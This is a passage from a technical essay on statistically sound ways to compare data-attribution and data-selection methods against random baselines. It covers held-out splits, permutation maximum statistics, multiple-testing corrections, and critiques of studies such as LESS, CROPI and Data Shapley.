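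New training seeds also can't remove the effect of reusing the same benchmark questions. For Llama3.2-1B, AutoSelection beat a random half of the data by 0.90 points. All of that lead came from GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. AutoSelection scored 26.78% on GPQA and the random half scored 19.41%, while guessing would get about 25%. On the other three benchmarks combined, the random half did better. The result for Qwen2.5-3B is more convincing, because AutoSelection beat the strongest alternative on the other three benchmarks and trailed it slightly on GPQA.

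Wu and colleagues kept two benchmarks of graph problems out of the search, so these benchmarks provide an independent check on both the questions and the task. The table gives AutoSelection's lead in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

| Compared with | Lead on the four benchmarks used in the search | Lead on the two held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 90,000 examples | 3.0 | 0.9 |
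| A random half | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Random recipe search | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| The strongest alternative for each model | 1.8 | 0.0 |

AutoSelection's advantage over a random half was slightly larger on the held-out benchmarks than on the others, and it had the same sign for all three models. If the advantage had come entirely from over-fitting, it should have disappeared on the held-out benchmarks. This is reasonable evidence that the recipes beat random selection, although each model's comparison used only one random half.

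Selection bias also affects the last row, which looks much worse for AutoSelection. The strongest alternative is the best of nine on each set of benchmarks, so its score benefits from luck too. AutoSelection had a similar advantage, as the best of 15, on the four benchmarks used in the search but not on the graph problems, so the zero probably understates how well it would do against any one alternative chosen in advance.

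## How can methods be compared without using up the test?

A developer who has scored 20 attribution methods on the same retrains can deal with selection bias in two ways. They can choose a method using some of the retrains and test it on the others. They can also use all the retrains and compare the winner with the best of 20 worthless methods, rather than with a single one. With a retraining bank, neither approach requires new training. Tests of the top *k* examples take more compute, because each method needs its own retrains.

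### Splitting the bank

A developer could split the 300 subsets and 2,000 queries of the CIFAR-10 bank published by Vary and colleagues as follows:

1. Before scoring any method, assign 200 subsets at random to selection and keep the other 100 as a confirmation set.
2. Split the queries in the same way, for instance 1,000 for selection and 1,000 for confirmation.
3. Score every method on the selection subsets and selection queries, and pick the best.
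4. Score that one method on the confirmation subsets and confirmation queries, and report the result.

The reported score isn't inflated, because luck in the first 200 subsets doesn't carry over to the other 100. This holds only if the developer uses those 100 subsets once. If they also test the runner-up on them and report whichever method does better, the score is inflated again, though by less.

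Splitting the subsets also separates the seeds on CIFAR-10, where every retrain has its own seed. The WikiText-2 bank uses the same 20 seeds for every subset, so the developer should choose a method using ten of them and test it with the other ten. Its queries are consecutive blocks of Wikipedia text, and splitting them by article keeps neighbouring blocks on the same side. Some methods, including TRAK, compute their scores from models trained on random halves of the data, and those models must not be ones trained on the confirmation subsets.

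The split requires no retraining, but it makes the final test less precise. For one query, a worthless method has a one-in-twenty chance of scoring above 0.10 with 300 subsets, or above 0.17 with 100. More seriously, earlier users of a public bank may already have seen all of it. If the developer included a method because a paper reported a high score on these 300 subsets, the method's results on the confirmation subsets influenced that choice.

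### Nested splitting for small banks

A bank of 50 subsets is too small to set a third aside, but the developer can use each subset for testing once. They divide the 50 subsets into five groups of ten. For each group, they choose the best method on the other 40 subsets and score it on the ten left out, then average the five scores. This is called nested splitting because the developer chooses a method again inside every round. If a method also has to be fitted to retrained outputs, the developer splits the 40 subsets once more, so that no method is fitted and compared on the same data.

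The average loses little precision because all 50 subsets contribute to it. If the methods are worthless, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.15 for one query, compared with 0.14 for a single method scored on all 50 subsets. But Spearman correlations on ten subsets come out too low, so the developer should apply Hoeffding's correction to each score.

The average of the five scores estimates how well a method chosen this way would do on new subsets. It isn't a score for any one method, because the rounds may pick different winners. If EK-FAC wins three rounds and TRAK wins two, the developer can't reliably tell them apart with this bank. Any two selection sets share 30 of their 40 subsets, so the five scores aren't independent and their spread doesn't give a valid standard error. Computing a p-value requires repeating all five rounds after each shuffle of the outputs.

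### Comparing the winner with the best of many shuffles

The maximum statistic uses the whole bank for both choosing and testing. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described the general procedure in 1993. For attribution methods, it works like this:

1. Compute each method's predicted outputs for every subset.
2. Score all *K* methods against the real outputs and record the best score.
3. Shuffle the rows of the output table, using the same shuffle for every method and query. Score all *K* methods again and record the best score.
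4. Repeat step 3 until there are 999 shuffled maxima.
5. Count the maxima that equal or exceed the real best score, add 1, and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

Each shuffled maximum is the best score from *K* methods that have no relation to the outputs, so the real winner has to score higher than the best of *K* methods would be likely to score by chance. With 20 independent methods, 50 subsets and one query, the score needed at the 5% level is about 0.40, up from about 0.24 for a single method.

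The usual alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. It also gives about 0.40 here, but it gives the same figure even when the 20 methods are near-copies of each other. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, note that such corrections make real effects harder to detect when the tests are strongly dependent. The table is based on bell-curve scores with the same correlation between every pair of methods.

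| Correlation between the methods' errors | Score needed by the best of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 |
| 1 (identical methods) | 0.24 |

The developer doesn't have to estimate this correlation. Shuffling changes the outputs but not each method's predictions, so two versions of EK-FAC that make nearly the same predictions also get nearly the same score in every shuffle, and the second version rarely raises the maximum. Meinshausen and colleagues prove that, with many tests, few real effects and dependence confined to small blocks, no other single-threshold procedure can detect appreciably more real effects at the same error rate.

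Methods other than the winner can also pass. If each method's score depends only on its own predictions and the outputs, the developer can compare every score with the same 5% threshold, and the chance of any false pass stays at 5%.

When scores are averaged over many queries, a method that uses one summed ranking for all queries has a wider null distribution than one that ranks separately for each query. Most of the shuffled maxima would then come from the summed ranking, which would set a high threshold for the other methods. The original procedure avoids this by converting each score to a p-value and recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle. Meinshausen and colleagues note that one round of shuffles is enough for both steps.

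This test requires no retraining, but passing it shows only that the winner is better than chance, not that it is better than the runner-up. The winner's score also remains inflated, so a developer still needs a confirmation set to measure the method's accuracy.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, use the same idea on a much larger search. They look for features, directions in a language model's internal activity, that are more active when the model answers introspective questions than when it gives practical instructions. One of their models has about 32,000 features. In each of 200 shuffles, they randomly reassign the answers to the two groups and record the largest difference in activity for any feature. But they rank features by a different, standardised score, and their top-ranked feature isn't the one with the largest raw difference.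 If the largest raw difference exceeds the shuffled maxima, this shows that some feature separates the groups. A claim about the top-ranked feature would require that feature's own raw difference to exceed them too.

### Repeating the whole selection in every null trial

The shuffles are valid only if each one repeats every step that led to the reported result. Suppose the developer picks the best of 20 methods on the real outputs and then shuffles the outputs for that method alone. The threshold falls back to 0.24, and if all 20 methods are independent and no better than random, the chosen one still passes 64% of the time.

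Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, show how to repeat a more complicated selection. They wanted to find which of the 384 attention heads in a small language model, Pythia-410M, make its answer depend on how often a symbol appears in the prompt. Attention heads are the parts of the model that move information between positions in a text. The search ranks all the heads by estimated effect, keeps 192, tests those one at a time, keeps 48, and builds a set of up to 12 by adding one head after another. A search this large could find a set that looked influential even if the count made no difference.

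The prompts come in matched pairs, one with a high count and one with a low count. In each null trial, the researchers swap the two labels in each pair with probability one half. They rerun the search on the swapped data, from the first ranking to the final set, and score the result on evaluation pairs whose labels are swapped separately. The real search scored 2.69, and none of the 99 null trials scored that high, so the p-value is 0.01, the smallest that 99 trials can give. The paper's 95% interval for the true chance that a null trial would score that high is 0 to 0.037.

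Li and colleagues required at least eight distinct pairs for this test, so they could apply it to only one of their four ways of ordering the symbols. In the other three, all prompts with the same count are identical, so there is only one distinct pair, and running that pair many times adds no evidence. They also point out that a low p-value rules out the null hypothesis about the labels but doesn't show that these heads are the only ones involved.

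For an attribution method, the repeated steps would include choosing the damping, the layers and the sign, and dropping methods that did badly in a first comparison. A developer who made a decision by looking at a plot can't repeat it 999 times, so they have to either turn it into a rule that code can follow or test the result on retrains they kept separate.

### Best of *K* for removal tests

When each method needs its own retrains, the developer can compare the best of *K* rankings with the best of *K* random draws. Shuffling a bank doesn't work in this case.

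*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* applies this principle to prompts. When a researcher tries *t* prompts on the same questions and reports the best accuracy, Yauney and Mimno (2024) compare that accuracy with the best of *t* classifiers that guess at random. If *F* is the probability that one guesser scores below the observed accuracy, the probability that the best of *t* guessers matches or beats that accuracy is 1 − *F*^*t*. On 100 questions with two options, one guesser averages 50% and the best of ten averages 57.5%.

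"Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning" tested six language models on 16 tasks, trying 200 sets of example questions in each experiment. The best prompt beat ordinary guessing in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those it didn't beat the best of 200 random guessers. This stricter baseline also better predicted whether a prompt would beat chance on held-out questions.

Yauney and Mimno can calculate the distribution for random guessers exactly, but a developer has to retrain models to measure the distribution for random removals. Suppose the developer tests ten rankings with one retrain each. If all ten are worthless, the best of them still has a 50% chance of beating the best of ten random draws. To pass at the 5% level, the best ranking has to beat all of 190 random retrains. If *K* worthless rankings and *B* random draws are exchangeable, the best result comes from a ranking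 with probability *K*/(*K* + *B*).

Choosing a method on a bank and then retraining only for the winner usually takes far fewer runs. The table shows how many retrains are needed to reach a p-value of 0.05 without assuming a bell curve, with one seed per set.

| Design | Bank | Rankings | Random draws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking chosen in advance | 0 | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Best of ten rankings | 0 | 10 | 190 | 200 |
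| Choose on an existing bank, test the winner | 0 | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Build a bank of 100 subsets, test the winner | 100 | 1 | 19 | 120 |
| Choose three finalists on an existing bank | 0 | 3 | 57 | 60 |

The bank's retrains can't serve as the random draws, because each leaves out half of the data while the flattery test removes a tenth. The main weakness of using a bank to choose a method is that the one with the highest LDS may not be the best at finding examples to remove. If the developer has enough compute, I would run the flattery test on the top two or three methods, especially when their scores on the bank are close.

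With 20 random draws and the t-test from the section on null distributions, testing the best of ten rankings would take only 30 retrains. Its result would have to be 2.9 standard deviations better than the random mean, compared with 1.8 for a ranking chosen in advance. The p-value would depend on the far tail of an assumed bell curve, and 20 draws are too few to check that tail.

Similar rankings also make the comparison with independent random draws too strict, because removing nearly the same examples ten times amounts to fewer than ten separate attempts. The developer can correct for this by randomly reassigning the training examples' identities in the same way across all ten rankings, so that the ten random sets overlap as much as the real ones do.

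### Tuning on development data

Wu, Yu and Rus (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Development-Tuned Representation Sensitivity for Medical QA Data Selection*, separate tuning from testing. They fine-tune a medical language model with 4 billion parameters on 128 questions selected from a larger pool. Their method takes the 512 questions on which the model is least certain and adds random noise to the model's final layer. It ranks each question by how often the noise changes the answer, plus a weight times how much the noise shrinks the leading answer's margin. These scores measure the model's uncertainty rather than the effect of training on a question, but a developer tuning an attribution method also needs to keep tuning separate from testing.

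They chose the weight separately for each of five datasets. They tried 26 combinations of dataset and weight with three seeds each, and scored all 78 fine-tuning runs on development questions. They then scored only the 15 winning runs, one per dataset and seed, on the test questions. On one small dataset, the winning weight scored 61.2% on the development questions and 54.0% on the test. Selection bias and harder test questions could both have contributed to the gap.

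Averaged over the datasets, the method scored 53.44% and a random choice from the same uncertain questions scored 51.95%. The paper's 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Because the paper also publishes every seed's test result, readers can do their own calculation:

| Seed | Tuned method | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 52.86% | 51.31% | 1.55 |
| 23 | 54.64% | 51.94% | 2.70 |
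| 37 | 52.80% | 52.59% | 0.21 |

The tuned method did better with all three seeds, but a one-sided t-test on the three differences gives a p-value of about 0.09. This is weak evidence of an advantage, and it applies only to these five sets of test questions.

Wu and colleagues say they had already evaluated the test questions in earlier analyses before designing the larger search, so they call the results exploratory. The random baseline also had only 15 runs and no search. A fairer control would try as many random selections per dataset as there were weights, choose the one that did best on the development questions, and test only that one. This would take 63 more runs.

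Tuning took a lot of compute even for such a small selection. Over the whole search, the model processed 91% as many training examples as it would have in training on the full pool with all three seeds.

### Protecting a public bank

Nobody knows how many methods have been tried on a public bank, and researchers base new methods on earlier scores, a practice statisticians call adaptive data analysis. The maximum statistic can't correct for this practice without a list of every method the researchers might have tried.

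*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, published in 2015 by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, proposes an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can see a training set but not the holdout set. For each question, the algorithm compares the answers from the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the answer from the training set, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

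In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one, so teams can't learn from a long series of tiny changes. Blum and Hardt proved limits on the resulting error and found that the rule worked well on submissions from a real competition.

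A host could adapt both rules to a retraining bank by publishing 200 of the 300 subsets with their outputs and keeping the other 100 secret. Researchers would submit attribution scores, and the host would compute the LDS on the secret subsets. The existing banks are fully public, so this would require new retrains.

Some of the theory behind the reusable holdout fits retrains well. The random subsets are independent draws from a known distribution, as the proofs require. The LDS is a rank correlation rather than an average over separate records, but replacing one subset among many can change it only slightly. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), later work extended the reusable holdout to measures with this low sensitivity.

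The number of retrains is the main obstacle. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of samples needed to keep the Ladder's error below ε is roughly proportional to *M*/ε³, where *M* is the number of accounts a participant controls. Ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping the error below 0.05 with one account would take 8,000 samples. Each subset counts as one sample however many queries are measured on it, so 100 secret subsets would guarantee only that the error stays below about 0.2, which is far more than the usual gap between good methods.

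These guarantees cover the worst case, including participants who deliberately attack the leaderboard. Ordinary researchers would probably over-fit much less, and on CIFAR-10 an average over 2,000 queries has a small random error even with few subsets. I think a secret set with a minimum margin would be useful even without a strong guarantee. For a model as small as the CIFAR-10 classifier, the host could also replace the secret subsets every year, which would take 100 retrains with one seed per subset.

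### Several behaviours and removal sizes

A developer who tests one ranking method on five behaviours has five chances of a false pass, even if they aren't choosing between methods. The right correction depends on which error rate they want to control.

Holm's method limits the chance of any false pass. The developer sorts the *m* p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false passes among all passes. The developer finds the largest *i* for which the *i*th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/*m*, and passes that test and all those with smaller p-values.

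Holm's method works whatever the relationship between the tests. Benjamini–Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence by dividing each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.28 for five tests. In an invented example, the five behaviours give these results:

| Behaviour | p-value | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
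|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.004 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Refusals | 0.011 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Invented facts | 0.020 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Rudeness | 0.030 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Long answers | 0.200 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Holm's method suits a developer who will release a model based on any single pass. Controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense when a developer is screening dozens of behaviours and plans to retest the promising ones.

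With a bank of retrained models, the maximum statistic can cover behaviours as well as methods. The developer measures every behaviour on the same models and, in each shuffle, records the smallest p-value over all combinations of method and behaviour. The correction is then smaller when the behaviours are correlated.

In removal tests, correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of random retrains needed. With five behaviours, Holm's method requires at least one p-value of 0.01 or less to find any significant result, which takes at least 99 random draws. The same 99 models can be reused for all five behaviours if they share a removal size and matching constraints. The total is then 104 retrains (99 random, plus one for each behaviour's ranking) instead of 500. Each additional removal size needs its own random draws, which is another reason to name one size in advance as the main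 test.

### A complete protocol

The flattery developer now has ten candidate methods and wants to know whether the best one finds examples worth removing. I would use this procedure:

1. **Fix the claim.** Write down the behaviour, the outcome measure, the removal size (1,000 examples), the properties that the random sets will match, the significance level (0.05) and the smallest useful advantage (2 points). List every method and setting that may compete, including the sign of each ranking.
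2. **Separate the prompts.** Write 400 flattery prompts on varied subjects. Use 200 for ranking and choosing, and leave the other 200 until the last test.
3. **Measure the noise.** Remove five random sets of 1,000 examples and retrain. With 19 random sets and one seed each, a ranking needs a true advantage of about 2.8 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of passing. If that is more than 2 points and training noise dominates, plan to average several seeds for every set.
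4. **Choose on a bank.** Retrain on 100 random halves of the data, score all the methods, and apply the maximum statistic with 999 shuffles. If even the best method looks like chance, stop. I would use a lenient level such as 0.20 here, because a method can find the most important examples and still have a low LDS.
5. **Freeze the winner.** Save its code, its settings and its list of 1,000 examples. Nothing may change after this step.
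6. **Run the confirming test.** Draw 19 new random sets under the matching constraints. Retrain on all 20 reduced datasets with the same recipe and new seeds, and evaluate every model in the same way on the 200 unused prompts.
7. **Apply the rule from step 1.** The ranking passes if it beats all 19 random sets and leads their average by at least 2 points.
8. **Publish every attempt.** Report all ten methods' scores on the bank, the outcome of each of the 20 final retrains, and any method that the developer abandoned.

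This takes 125 retrains with one seed per set, or 25 if a suitable bank already exists. Using four seeds per set in the final test adds 60.

If the winner fails, the developer may want to try the runner-up. They can keep the 19 random models, but the runner-up is a second attempt, so it should reach a p-value of 0.025. That takes at least 39 random draws, or 20 more retrains plus the runner-up's own. By then the developer has also seen results on the 200 confirmation prompts. If those results influenced the decision to try again, the second test needs new prompts.

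## Do influence-based rankings beat random when choosing what to train on?

Instruction fine-tuning teaches a language model to follow requests by training it on instructions paired with good responses. Public collections contain hundreds of thousands of these pairs, so a developer who cares about one task may want to train on only the few thousand most useful for it. Researchers usually check such a ranking with a keep-top-*k* test against a random selection of the same size. The published comparisons disagree, partly because they use different data and budgets, and partly because several include too few random runs to reliably detect a difference of one or two points.

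### How LESS chooses examples

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, applied influence scores to this problem. Their method, also called LESS, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on a random sample of the data, and save a checkpoint after each pass.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of the loss on each query example from the target task.
3. For each candidate training example, compute the parameter update that the training algorithm (Adam) would make after seeing it.
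4. Compress both with a random projection, to a few thousand numbers each.
5. Take the cosine similarity between the query's gradient and the candidate's update, and average it over the checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate.
6. Give each candidate its highest similarity to any query example, and keep the candidates with the highest scores.

A high score means training on the candidate should move the parameters in roughly the direction that lowers the loss on a query example. The method doesn't estimate curvature, so the score is simpler than Koh and Liang's influence function. The cosine also removes differences in gradient size, which depend partly on response length.

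With 5% of the pool, or 13,533 examples, LESS beat random selection by 2 to 5 points for every model and evaluation dataset in the original experiments. That meets the 2-point minimum effect from the flattery example. A single run must lead three random draws by 3.4 standard deviations to be significant, so a 2-point lead would pass only if the standard deviation was below 0.6 points, and a 5-point lead only if it was below 1.5. The agreement between models and datasets is stronger evidence than any one margin, though if the models were all trained on the same unusually poor random subset, LESS would look better on every one of them.

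Training on the 5% that LESS selected often beat training on the full dataset too. This result is more striking, but it is weaker evidence for the ranking, because a random 5% might also beat the full dataset.

### Does general-purpose selection beat random?

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2025) found that random subsets often beat the full dataset. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an older language model, on data chosen by four popular strategies. Alpagasus uses another language model to grade each example, Longest takes those with the longest responses, Cherry selects instructions that are difficult for the model, and DEITA adds examples that differ from those already chosen. None of the four uses influence scores or a target task, but the study is a useful test of how well published gains carry over to new settings.

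The researchers selected up to 10,000 examples from datasets of 15,000 to 196,000, using four datasets and four benchmarks. They ran each random baseline with three seeds. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two responses is better, only DEITA consistently beat random selection. The other three strategies would therefore fail if they had to beat the random mean, the loosest threshold, in every setting.

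DEITA's result is probably not luck. If it beat random selection at budgets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 on all four datasets, as the paper's wording suggests, a strategy no better than random would do the same about once in 4,096 attempts. At least one of four such strategies would do so about once in 1,000. These odds treat the 12 comparisons as independent, which is optimistic because a larger selection may contain most of a smaller one.

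The individual comparisons are much noisier. The researchers used 300 AlpacaEval prompts, so a strategy has to win on about 55% of them before its lead is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts alone, and this threshold doesn't account for training noise. The paper highlights Cherry, which was the best strategy on the Dolly dataset with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. But Dolly has only 15,000 examples, so any two selections of 10,000 share at least half their examples, and a random selection shares two-thirds with any other on average. The strategies had little room to differ at that size, so the reversal may be noise.

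The results also depended on the benchmark. Random selection was the worst option when Diddee and Ippolito measured only MMLU, but it was competitive when they averaged over a wider set of tasks. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, training on all the data beat training on either random or selected subsets.

Even so, the strategies seem to find useful examples. When the researchers drew random subsets from only the examples that no strategy had picked, the resulting models did worse than the others in most evaluations. But the strategies don't seem to find useful examples reliably enough to justify the price. Running Cherry on Dolly cost about $32 in rented computing, compared with about $5 for fine-tuning on the whole dataset.

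### Separating the scores from the selection rule

Diddee and Ippolito suggest that selection may work better when the developer has a specific target. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They separate how a method represents each example as a list of numbers from how it picks examples once their similarity to the queries is known. Earlier studies changed both at once, along with the dataset and the budget, so readers couldn't tell which change had helped.

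In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 to 10,000 examples from Tulu V2, a pool of about 198,000. The five target tasks cover reasoning, programming, school mathematics, multilingual question answering and professional knowledge. The researchers compared the gradients from LESS with two kinds of text representation: RDS+, which uses the model's internal activations, and EMBED, which uses a small sentence encoder.

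One experiment tested whether loss on the queries rises as the training examples become less similar to them. For each representation, the researchers sorted the pool from most to least similar to the queries, divided it into ten bands, and trained on 500 examples from each band. With the LESS gradients, the loss rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. The other two representations showed little or no consistent pattern, and on some tasks the farthest band gave the lowest loss. These results are good evidence that the gradient scores carry information about training.

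Lower query loss didn't always produce a better model. The nearest band chosen by EMBED gave higher test scores than the nearest band chosen by LESS on four of the five tasks, even though its query loss was much higher. The small query sets may be part of the reason, since the mathematics task had only eight query examples and the multilingual task had nine. Data that lowers the loss on eight worked solutions may not be the best data for training a model to do mathematics.

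Nayak and colleagues compared the representations at different budgets using a round-robin rule, which takes the best remaining match for each query in turn. LESS led by a clear margin on three tasks. RDS+ was best on school mathematics, and random selection was competitive on programming at the larger budgets. Random subsets also matched or beat the text representations on some tasks, including the multilingual one. Random selection generally did worst at small budgets and caught up as the budget grew.

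The rule for picking examples also mattered. The original LESS method scores each candidate by its best match to any query, which Nayak and colleagues call doubly greedy selection. Suppose there are two queries, and 1,000 candidates have a similarity of 0.8 to the first, but no candidate has a similarity above 0.5 to the second. When selecting 1,000 examples, the doubly greedy rule picks all of them for the first query, whereas round-robin picks 500 for each. The doubly greedy rule consistently did worse than the other rules on three of the five tasks. A developer who tested the gradient scores only with this rule could have blamed the scores for a fault in the rule.

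### Which threshold would these results meet?

The main experiments used three training seeds for each selected subset, but the random baseline used three different subsets with one seed each. The error bars for LESS therefore show only training noise, while those for random selection also include the variation between subsets.

With three random subsets, a ranking can't reach a rank-based p-value below 0.25 for any one task and budget. Five tasks and five budgets give 25 comparisons, and a worthless ranking would beat all three random subsets in about six of them. A ranking with a clear lead on three tasks at most budgets wins more often than that, but the budgets aren't independent tests. On this pool, LESS with round-robin selection beats the random mean on most tasks, especially at small budgets, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim at the 5% level.

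The ranking of methods also changed with the data. When Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with 200,000 examples from a newer collection, Dolci Instruct, the two text representations often matched or beat LESS on reasoning, programming and mathematics, but LESS stayed ahead on multilingual questions across all five models. No selection rule was consistently best, and random selection was again competitive at larger budgets. DATE-LM also found no method that was best overall.

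LESS was at a disadvantage in some of these comparisons. At a budget of 10,000, it selected shorter texts than RDS+ and EMBED did on every task, so models trained on its selections saw fewer tokens. Matching the number of tokens would show how much this mattered. But in the maths experiment by Lee, Han and colleagues, LESS had more tokens than random selection.

Nayak and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the best possible selection can gain over a random one. Its main term is proportional to *B*^(−1/*d*), where *B* is the number of examples selected and *d* is the number of dimensions in the representation. With the 8,192 dimensions used for LESS, this term falls by only 0.04% between 500 and 10,000 examples, far too little to explain why random selection caught up. They note that the effective dimension may be much lower, and with ten dimensions the term would fall by 26%. A simpler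 explanation is that the pool contains a limited number of especially relevant examples, so larger selections have to include more ordinary ones.

In another experiment, the researchers computed LESS scores with models of only 135 million parameters and used them to choose data for the 7-billion-parameter model. These selections matched or beat random selection on every task, and on some tasks they beat selections based on the larger model's own gradients. If LESS worked because its scores accurately described the larger model, the small models' scores should have done worse. A successful selection is therefore weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

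### Is any training better than none?

The experiments also include a zero-shot baseline, the model's score before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a professional-knowledge benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored higher before fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on selected data. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the pool may have contained nothing that could improve the model further, or that benchmark questions may have leaked into the model's original training data.

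Without the untuned model as a baseline, a harmful method can look like a success. Suppose a model scores 50% before fine-tuning, 44% after training on random examples and 47% after training on the top-ranked examples. The ranking beats random by three points, possibly with a very low p-value, but the developer would do better not to fine-tune. The result shows only that the ranking chose less harmful data than random selection did.

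The zero-shot comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Nayak and colleagues evaluated the fine-tuned models with a chat format and the original models without it. Some of the difference could come from the format. A developer deciding whether to fine-tune still needs to know which version scores higher.

### Updating the ranking during training

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide some of the more favourable evidence in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*. They use reinforcement learning to train models to solve mathematics problems. A program checks the model's answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Their method, CROPI, ranks all the problems again at the start of each training phase and trains on the top tenth.

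The score compares the update from a training problem with the update from a small validation set, using cosine similarity as LESS does. Computing this exactly would require new attempts at every problem in each phase, and generating attempts takes about nine times as long as a training step. CROPI therefore reuses attempts that the original model made before training and reweights them by how likely the current model is to produce them.

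The main experiment uses Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and a pool of 47,000 problems. The table gives the average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 64.24% zero-shot before this training, and every choice of data improved on that score.

| Training problems | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All 47,000 | 68.04% | 69.42% |
| A random tenth, redrawn each phase | 67.29% | 68.04% |
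| The top tenth by influence, ranked once | 68.56% | 68.70% |
| A tenth with mixed success, chosen once | 68.35% | 69.26% |
| CROPI, ranked again each phase | 69.49% | 70.26% |

After 1,000 steps, CROPI scored 2.22 points higher than random selection and 0.84 points higher than training on the full dataset. The random baseline used the same phases and amount of data as CROPI, so neither can explain CROPI's lead over random selection.

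However, the random baseline may include many problems that CROPI would never choose. CROPI leaves out problems that the original model solves in every saved attempt or in none, because those attempts give no training signal. This leaves about 19,000 of the 47,000 problems. If the random baseline drew from all 47,000, as the paper's description suggests, many of its problems were ones from which the model could initially learn little or nothing.

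The method in the fourth row of the table gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It keeps only problems the model sometimes solves, without using influence scores, and reached 69.26%. CROPI beat it by 1.00 point, less than half of CROPI's lead over random. The comparison isn't exact, because the fourth-row method selected problems only once. A better control would draw a new random tenth of the 19,000 usable problems in each phase.

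Influence scores did less well when Zhu and colleagues ranked the problems only once. The resulting selection beat random by 0.66 points but trailed both the full dataset and the simple filter. CROPI's advantage therefore seems to depend on updating the ranking as the model learns.

The table in the paper gives one result for each condition, with no spread across seeds. Each figure averages five neighbouring evaluations from the same training curve, which smooths out short-term fluctuations but not differences between runs. If each condition had one run, the 2.22-point lead would be significant at the 5% level only if we knew that the standard deviation between runs was below about 0.95 points. For the 0.84-point lead over the full dataset, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.36. CROPI meets the 2-point minimum effect and beats the random result, but a method no better than random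 would beat a single random run half the time. The results after 500 and 1,000 steps can't count as two successes, because the later model continues training from the earlier one.

CROPI also beat training on the full dataset with two other models, by 1.19 points on the target benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 0.82 points with a second 1.5-billion-parameter model. These results make it less likely that CROPI's gains came from a lucky run, but the researchers tested the random baseline only on the first model.

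### How exact scores can choose worse than chance

Noisy scores can keep a ranking from beating random. Even exact scores can produce bad subsets, because a single number per example doesn't show which examples duplicate each other.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, show this for Data Shapley, a scoring method from game theory. If training examples are added one at a time and the model is retrained after each addition, an example's Shapley value is the average change in validation accuracy when it is added, over all possible orders. To choose *k* examples, developers take those with the highest values. Some studies found that this clearly beat random selection, and others found no advantage.

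Their argument treats data selection as a hypothesis test:

1. Choosing data means deciding which of two subsets would produce the better model.
2. The developer knows only the Shapley values, one for each example, and not the accuracy of a model trained on each subset.
3. With *n* examples there are 2^*n* − 1 non-empty subsets, each with its own accuracy. Very different sets of accuracies can therefore produce the same *n* values.
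4. In all but trivial cases, one possible set of accuracies makes the first subset better and another makes the second better, although the Shapley values are identical.
5. Any rule based only on the values has to give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

In the worst case, a rule based on Shapley values is no more reliable than a coin toss at identifying whether the second subset is better. The lowest rate at which the rule correctly identifies that the subset is better, plus the lowest rate at which it correctly identifies that it isn't, is at most 1, and a coin toss also achieves 1.

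The paper's example has three sources of training data and a validation set divided equally between three subjects, called arithmetic, biology and history here. In the first case, each source teaches a different subject. In the second, sources 1 and 2 each teach both arithmetic and biology, and source 3 teaches history.

| Sources used | Accuracy in the first case | Accuracy in the second case |
|---|---|---|
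| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every source has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. In the second case, source 1 adds 2/3 if it arrives before source 2 and nothing if it arrives after it, which averages to 1/3. The developer therefore can't tell from the values that sources 1 and 2 are redundant.

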